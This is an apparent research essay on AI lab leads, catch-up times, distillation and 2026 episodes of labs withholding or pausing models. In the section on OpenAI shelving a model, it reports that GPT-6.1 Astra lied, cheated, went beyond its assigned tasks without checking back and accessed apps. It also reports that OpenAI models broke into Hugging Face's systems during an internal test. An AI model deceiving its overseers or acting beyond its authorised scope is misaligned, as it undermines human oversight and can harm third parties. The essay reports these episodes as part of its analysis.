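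Counting from o1's release may also make the followers look faster than they were. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some school mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. Rivals who believed those reports had some evidence that such a model was feasible up to ten months before they saw o1.

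OpenAI made DeepSeek's work somewhat harder by withholding details of o1. The R1 paper describes two unsuccessful approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible answers. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used something similar. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which DeepSeek denied doing deliberately. But users could not see o1's full reasoning, which would have been the most useful output to copy.

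The evidence suggests that o1 led other labs to give an existing idea higher priority. If OpenAI had kept quiet, another lab would probably have produced a comparable model at most a few months to a year later than it did. That delay is much shorter than the 5 to 10 years in the LessWrong comment, although that figure was for a halt by three labs. DeepSeek was not one of the three and already had the algorithm it needed. But that algorithm is a simplified version of one that OpenAI published in 2017, so OpenAI had already given away some of the help that a halt in 2024 would have been meant to withhold.

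A trailing lab can also speed up others, as DeepSeek did with R1. Within days of its release, a team at Berkeley had reproduced the main effect on a simple number game for about $30. DeepSeek had disclosed what OpenAI had kept secret, which helped the Berkeley team much as the Washington team's code had helped the Brown students copy GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called DeepSeek an invigorating competitor and said the company would "pull up some releases". If DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself, smaller labs would have had less to copy and OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry.

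The last column below estimates how much longer followers would have taken if OpenAI had stayed silent. For ChatGPT, it estimates the delay in the rush of investment and rival products, because other labs already had chatbots. Only the GPT-3 figure is a published estimate. The others are rough judgments from the evidence above.

| Release | What OpenAI disclosed | How long followers took | Likely extra delay if OpenAI had stayed silent |
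|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Design, test scores, source of the data and the smallest model | Under 4 months for a similar model, 6 for a public copy | Up to a few months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Design and test scores, then access for approved users | 7 months for a better model, 23 for a deliberate copy | About 6 months (range 1 to 18) |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A free product, with only an outline of the method | Under 4 months | About 3½ months if GPT-4 had still come out in March 2023, longer if not |
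| o1, September 2024 | Test scores and the general approach, but no detailed method | 10 weeks for a preview, 4 months for R1 | A few months to a year |

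## What happened when labs held back in 2026

In those four cases, followers reacted to an OpenAI release or announcement. In 2026, several labs held something back instead. Anthropic withheld a model in April, the US government forced it to withdraw two more in June, and OpenAI slowed its research in August and shelved a model in September. Elon Musk's AI company, a trailing lab, leased a large data centre to Anthropic in May. None of these was a full halt like lab A's in the three-lab example, but the dates roughly show how quickly rivals filled the gaps.

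### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In tests, the model found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and wrote working attacks that used them without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, mainly because of these hacking skills, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). About 40 organizations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them.

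Withholding the model gained no time under the rule of first arrival, and announcing it made even a delay to the second lab less likely. Anthropic published the model's test scores, described what it could do, and reported that it had improved faster than the earlier trend and that the extra progress had not come from AI speeding up the research. Managers at other labs still didn't know how to build such a model, but they now knew that it was possible in early 2026, what scores to aim for, and that they didn't need to automate their research first. Withholding the model did keep it away from criminals and from rivals hoping to distill it.

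Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten, and no earlier model had succeeded at all. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on various shorter hacking tasks.

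This was the first time an outside evaluator had recorded a rival at about the same level, but AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It later tested a newer one and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed the 32-step attack | Completed a second simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
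| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in later results | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Its report *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing members was about seven months ahead of the trend and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, though the margins of error overlap.

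OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the model "competitive with Mythos Preview" on a test of writing attacks against known flaws in a browser's code. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete one. The first OpenAI model to fit Anthropic's April description was GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

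OpenAI took 23 days, 80 days or almost five months to catch up, depending on what counts as the same level. By the strictest standard, Anthropic's estimate of at least six months was only slightly too long.

The announcement can't have helped OpenAI much with GPT-5.5. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining the model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. In April, Altman said OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model (80,000 Hours, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, 2026). OpenAI was already close, through its own research or what it had learned from Anthropic's earlier models.

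The announcement had more time to influence GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI's managers could have moved people and chips to cybersecurity after seeing Anthropic's scores, but nobody can tell whether they did without knowing what they had planned in March. If they changed nothing, OpenAI would have moved just as fast had Anthropic stayed silent. The dates are as consistent with that as with the announcement saving OpenAI several months.

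Project Glasswing seems to have helped defenders. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. Some of that increase may have come from spending rather than from the model, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Still, even a few months before rivals released similar models could help defenders, so Anthropic's restraint may have been worthwhile even if it did not delay OpenAI.

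### Three weeks off the market

Anthropic released an improved model, Mythos 5, to vetted partners on 9 June. It also offered the public Fable 5, a version with safeguards that limited help with hacking and other dangerous work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts. The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

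OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the order. It had already spent several weeks testing the model's safeguards, so it had probably started preparing for the launch before Anthropic's models became unavailable. But OpenAI couldn't take full advantage of their absence, because the government asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at first. In the last days of June, neither company had its best model on general sale, so most customers had to use older or weaker ones.

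This episode is weak evidence that a leader can stop without affecting its rivals, because the order stopped Anthropic from selling two models but not from developing new ones. DW reported that the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, which may have slowed research a little. But Anthropic could have used the chips that normally ran Fable 5 for research.

Rivals also kept everything they had learned from Anthropic since April, and Anthropic could still make discoveries that might reach them later.

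Even a complete 19-day research halt would have been hard to detect. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, a follower six months behind got half of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped for 19 days, the follower's speed would fall by about 5%. Anthropic might have finished its next model up to 19 days late. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have taken nine or ten weeks.

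The episode is also weak evidence about race pressure. Anthropic hadn't chosen to stop and was publicly trying to get its models back on sale, so OpenAI had no reason to think its rival had given up.

### OpenAI slows down, then shelves a model

OpenAI came closer to a research halt in August. During an internal test in July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (MacRumors, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that the unreleased Astra might have "Critical" hacking skills, a danger level in its safety rules that none of its models had reached. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

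On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of its other Astra work were still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which it estimated would increase the compute needed to run them by about 20%.

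Unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI had chosen to hold back research, but it continued smaller training runs and didn't stop for long. It released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after disclosing the pause. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the company's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, although Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two days earlier. If the claim was right, OpenAI paused and still came out ahead, as expected when a pause is shorter than the lab's lead.

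The August pause may have delayed Astra by two weeks, or by less if OpenAI's researchers worked on other parts of the model in the meantime. The run that stayed on hold probably mattered more, because it was meant for later models. OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have finished those models, so their delay could be anything from a few days to several months.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was restraint. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", with both Anthropic and OpenAI holding models back. Siegler thought the labs might really be alarmed, but noted that cynics could suspect them of cutting costs before going public or of having run out of chips. A lab short of chips gives up little by pausing, because it couldn't have gone much faster anyway.

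On 28 September, in the same month that the heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's tests had found high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

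Rivals soon had newer models than the one OpenAI was still selling. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon its new top model and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI returned that month with GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded.

| When | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
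| Late September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October | Misses the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 appear in independent tests |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes scores for GPT-6 Astra and three of these rival models. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on seven of the ten directly comparable tests, and Fable 5.2 beat it on all ten. Anthropic chose the tests, but customers who wanted a better model than GPT-6 Astra didn't have to wait for OpenAI to release one.

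OpenAI's shelving probably did little to bring Google's and Anthropic's models out sooner. Labs usually need months to train and test a new frontier model, so both companies must have been working on theirs well before 28 September. They might have moved a launch forward by a week or two, but there is no evidence that they did. By holding back, OpenAI gave them a chance to overtake it with models they were going to release anyway.

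The effect on OpenAI's own progress is also unclear. GPT-6.2 Astra came out between one day and two months after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. But OpenAI might already have planned to release GPT-6.2 in November. If so, shelving GPT-6.1 cost it some sales but didn't delay the more capable model. If its researchers had to spend October finding out why GPT-6.1 was deceptive, GPT-6.2 may have come out a month late.

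OpenAI could also have learned a lot from GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wanted to develop models safely whether they stayed inside the company or went to users. That suggests OpenAI might have limited internal use too, but Ray's report doesn't establish that it did.

Rivals learned less about what was feasible from the news that OpenAI had shelved its model than from the Mythos announcement. They already knew that GPT-6 Astra existed, and a slightly better version a month later would not have surprised them. It may have been more useful for them to learn that OpenAI had run into a problem with deception, since they could look for the same problem in their own models.

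### A trailing lab leases its computers to a leader

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, leased its original data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI in February, and on 6 May SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would get the data centre's entire capacity. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), this was more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Anthropic would receive within the month.

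Anthropic had been limiting how much customers could use its models because it was short of computing power. Dario Amodei said its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported. But xAI kept its other data centre, Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok, while Colossus 2 used a single type and was meant for training frontier models. So xAI may have given up very little research. It was also acting for commercial reasons ahead of SpaceX's planned share sale,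 and had not promised to slow down.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, or running finished models for customers. Leasing those chips can still speed up research, because it leaves more of Anthropic's other chips for its researchers. Labs often move computing power between uses. In the spring, for example, OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free chips for GPT-5.5.

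The deal bears on the argument about race pressure. When one of Gan's three identical labs almost stopped its research, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spent on research from 50% to 35% and finished two months later. But a rival that received 43% more computing power could make the same cut and still do as much research as before, so the two-month delay would disappear.

For Colossus 1 to have had the same effect on Anthropic, its 220,000 chips would have to equal at least 43% of what Anthropic already had, which would be true if Anthropic had fewer than about half a million comparable chips. Since xAI stayed in the race, it probably relieved less pressure than the lab in Gan's model did, so a smaller transfer would have been enough to cancel the benefit.

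These figures don't show that the lease made Anthropic's models arrive sooner. If SpaceX had refused, Anthropic might have leased chips from another company, perhaps later or at a higher price. It might also have used all the extra capacity to serve customers, whose demand was growing much faster than it had planned for. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally in February, so the lease can't explain the company's lead at that point. The lease could have helped later models, but outsiders can't tell how much without seeing Anthropic's internal computing budgets.

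The lease does show that someone seeking restraint from a trailing lab should ask where its resources will go. If xAI had slowed its research and left Colossus 1 idle, its rivals would have gained nothing from the chips. By leasing them to Anthropic, SpaceX earned money and eased a shortage at a leading lab.

When trailing labs hold back, their money can also go to the leaders. Siegler noted in August that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable letting other companies lead at the frontier, though both companies still had teams trying to build frontier models. Both had also invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. If they moved money from their own models to those two labs, they could speed up frontier development.

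## How far apart the labs are

In the three-lab example, a halt by lab A gained four months, the length of its lead, plus any further delay caused by B losing help. Researchers have tried to measure the leads of real labs, mostly by comparing their models' test scores.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, one point represents about 26 days of progress, and seven points represent six months.

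Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With scores rising 14 points a year, that five-point lead amounted to more than four months of progress. But by 26 November, 17 days later, OpenAI had drawn level, with both companies at 174 on a scoreboard published by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

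The conversion was wrong because scores jump with each release instead of rising smoothly. OpenAI must have nearly finished its next model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the five-point gap mostly reflected which company had released a model most recently. The smooth rate works better for labs that are many months apart, because one release makes less difference.

Google was also close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. That tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and left Google three points, or about two and a half months, behind GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Artificial Analysis ranked a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its own index. Between September and November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had the top model on one of the two indexes.

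The figures for Meta and xAI are older. In Epoch AI's scores, Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April 2026, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Two weeks after Muse Spark came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Meta's gap to the leader then grew to more than three and a half months at the usual rate of score increase.

xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, three months after o3's release. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which beat it a month later. If those estimates are even roughly right, xAI was short of something other than chips.

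### Chinese and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Many of the best come from Chinese labs, so researchers often use them to judge how far China is behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. But if progress is 14 points a year, an eight-point gap is almost seven months.

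The estimated gap depends on the method used to measure it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher, was five months older, and GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, was more than eight months older. scaling01 explains that comparing a follower with the next model above it makes the gap look short, while comparing it with the next one below makes the gap look long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between them. Dividing Kimi K2.6's distance from the best public score by the 14-point rate gives a gap of a little over five months.

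Percentage gaps are easy to misread because a small one can represent a long time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference as 2.7%. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored only 4% below the best public score, but that gap corresponded to more than five months.

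The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, putting the Chinese lab DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking. It compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings for later models and other skills.

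| What was compared with the best closed or American models | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | published October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese models, general ability | Epoch AI | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | NIST | April 2026 | about 8 months |
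| GLM-5.2, hacking | AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, judging photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. They don't show a clear trend, partly because the evaluators used different tests. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated three to six months in May 2025 and described the gap as shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the followers had gained ground by mid-2026.

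AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Soon afterwards, British and American officials tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The gap is large, but converting it into months requires knowing when an American model would have scored 32%.

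A lead measured in months can also shrink without the follower catching up, because the leader may be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, a seven-point gap means that the follower is three months behind instead of six. But a follower still moving at the old rate would need six months to cover those seven points.

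The top score on Epoch's index rose five points in the ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, about twice the old rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

### What labs have but haven't released

All of these comparisons use release dates, but a lab may have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Grok 4 came three months after o3's release but more than six months after its announcement. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the public couldn't use a model of that class until June.

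If two labs each test their models for three months before release, the gap between their release dates correctly shows how far one leads the other. If one tests for five months and the other for one, the cautious lab looks four months slower than it is. A lab that holds back models out of restraint can therefore appear to trail when it is ahead.

This problem affects comparisons with open-weight labs too. Tech Jack Solutions reports Epoch AI's view that closed labs' unpublished models may make the true lag longer than four months. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. If so, the best downloadable model is no longer a good guide to what Chinese labs can do, and the open-weight figures may overstate China's lag behind the United States.

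Outside evaluators with access to a lab can see more, but they can't always publish it. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the main conclusions but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals could still learn from it, though companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

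Even public models are becoming harder to compare. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A test can't show which of two leading models is better if both solve nearly everything in it.

### Different leaders for different tasks

Models with similar scores on a single index can still differ widely in how well they do other tasks. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index.

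Google does best on another measure, how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Of the questions each model didn't answer correctly in Artificial Analysis's autumn tests, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 4%. In April, Mythos Preview had done better than GPT-5.5 on some of the hacking tests and worse on others.

A different company may therefore lead in each capability. If Anthropic halted, it might delay AI that can do office work well without delaying AI that can recognize the limits of its own knowledge. People who want to delay a dangerous capability need to know which lab leads in it, and the overall index doesn't show that. They have even less evidence about automated AI research, which takes place inside the labs.

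The tied scores also mean that a long delay may require two labs to halt together. If both would reach a capability in the same week, a halt by only one of them delays it by at most a few days, plus any extra time the other lab needs without the first lab's help.

### Two labs, the same result

Test scores measure the models that labs have released. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the same mathematical discoveries, which gives another way to estimate the lead.

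The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is a logic problem in which a computer looks for values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October that its AI had found. Anthropic also posted a refutation. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

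Anthropic's model found the algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published its work, so it didn't get the idea from that publication. The ten days don't measure Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI must have needed some time to check and write up its result before releasing it. OpenAI's AI could have found its algorithm before or after 16 October.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and mathematicians had been trying to settle it since the late 1970s. It is likely that both labs had proofs ready and that the first announcement prompted the second, because OpenAI probably didn't find and check a proof in the hours after Anthropic published. The shared date therefore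 shows that both labs had succeeded by then, but not how far apart their discoveries were.

The results still suggest that neither lab was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. If either had halted at the start of October, the other would probably have published both results on about the same dates, unless it was relying on its rival for hints.

Rumours could have supplied such hints. A lab can learn from a rumour that a problem is solvable and which way the answer went, without seeing any of the proof, so it stops trying to prove something false. A rumour about the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been especially useful because many researchers had assumed it was true when proving other results.

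A lab can also act on a rumour quickly now. OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If the complexity results needed a similar effort, a hint a week before publication would have left enough time to act on it. But a lab that can set its models to work on every famous open problem has less need for a hint about which to try.

The matching pairs are also a selected sample, because they leave out the discoveries that only one lab made. The old lists of inventions with several inventors had the same problem.

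### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The solution shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the solution.

Live Science reported the dispute over credit in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

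On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI succeeded partly because it heard which method looked promising, which let it finish in four days and publish before the people it had heard about. The hint might have saved OpenAI weeks, or years if its researchers would otherwise have pursued a different method. If OpenAI is right, the two groups chose the same method independently, and neither would have slowed the other by staying silent.

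The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI could be telling the truth about not having seen the work even if somebody there had heard about it, and hearing about it might have been enough. The two groups could also have chosen the same method because specialists already thought it was the best available.

If the method did leak, a lab can't expect to keep a result secret just by not publishing it. Its researchers work with outsiders, talk to friends at other companies and sometimes use a rival's tools. A lab that stops the research altogether has no new result to leak.

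### A short lead can hide heavy dependence

A follower can stay close to the leader by doing good research or by copying quickly. The table compares two hypothetical followers that both stay four steps behind a leader moving two steps a month. The last two rows use Gan's catch-up formula and assume steady speeds.

| | Strong researcher | Fast copier |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 1.8 steps a month | 0.4 steps a month |
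| Share of the gap it closes each month by copying | 5% | 40% |
| Distance behind the leader | 2 months | 2 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader halts | 2.1 months | 4 months |
| Delay to a capability the leader would have reached a year after halting | 3.4 months | 52 months |

If the leader halted permanently, the follower that is strong at research would barely slow down, while the one that copies quickly would take more than four extra years to reach the later capability. An outsider couldn't tell the two apart from test scores alone.

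Chinese labs probably borrow a lot, partly because they lag less than their shortage of computing power would predict. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, a Chinese lab that learned nothing from the leader would fall almost six months further behind every year, or about 17 months over three years. But Chinese models have averaged seven months behind since 2023, and CAISI's estimate for April 2026 was about eight.

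Nearly half of the followers' progress must therefore have come from sources other than their own research. The share may be higher for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, combined. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, Zhipu's own research would move at less than a third of Anthropic's pace. More than two-thirds of its progress would have to come from elsewhere, compared with 81% for China in Gan's model.

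These shares are upper estimates of borrowing because the calculation assumes that the followers use each chip no better than the leaders do. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Epoch AI newsletter that contains the spending comparison, points out that labs with little computing power can try to use it more efficiently, and the calculation cannot distinguish that kind of engineering from copying.

### Distillation and falling costs

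Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the form of copying American labs complain about most. The follower gets examples of good work without having to work out how to produce them, but it can only learn from a model the leader has already made available. A lab that relied mainly on distillation would therefore stay close behind the leader and rarely pass it.

Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind American ones because of large-scale distillation and loopholes in chip export controls. It thinks American labs are at least several months ahead, and that their lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if governments stopped the distillation and closed the loopholes. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has good reasons to emphasize their copying over their skill. Its forecast also combines the effects of distillation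 and chips, which makes it hard to tell how much distillation alone contributes.

Independent writers agree that copying matters but are less sure how much. tilmanr and Schaeffer focus on distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and would be relatively easy to reduce. *America First*, a newsletter post, concludes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 definitely borrows something from American models, and that slowing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere. But it credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs have since adopted.

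Gan's model leaves out the ideas that leading labs borrow from trailing ones. If American labs depend on some Chinese ideas, a halt by a trailing lab could delay the leader even if it didn't reduce race pressure. The effect is probably modest, since a leader with more computing power can test more of its own ideas.

Followers also benefit from arriving later. Prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, by the time a follower eight months behind reaches a given score, that score costs less than a fifth of what it did when the leader reached it.

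That figure covers the cost of running models, but the computing needed to train them has fallen too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninetieth of the computing that xAI had used for Grok 4, and its model scored slightly higher less than seven months later. This comparison is unusually favorable to Moonshot, because Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is speculative and xAI seems to have used far more computing than it needed. Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher.

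Falling costs help explain how labs with little money can stay within months of the leaders. If the leading lab halted, the effect on these labs would depend on why costs are falling. They would still benefit from better chips and their own improvements, but would no longer get new methods and model outputs from the leading lab.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, most outsiders couldn't train on its outputs, so the decision came close to testing how much followers need a leader's outputs. Six months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking, about the usual lag for open-weight models. But since April, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, which had hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. Withholding a leading model denies followers much less if the runner-up keeps selling one that is nearly as good.

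## Company rules and the dispute over whose restraint to seek

When several labs are nearly level, each can argue that stopping alone would achieve little. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included that concern in their safety rules.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, which could have forced it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

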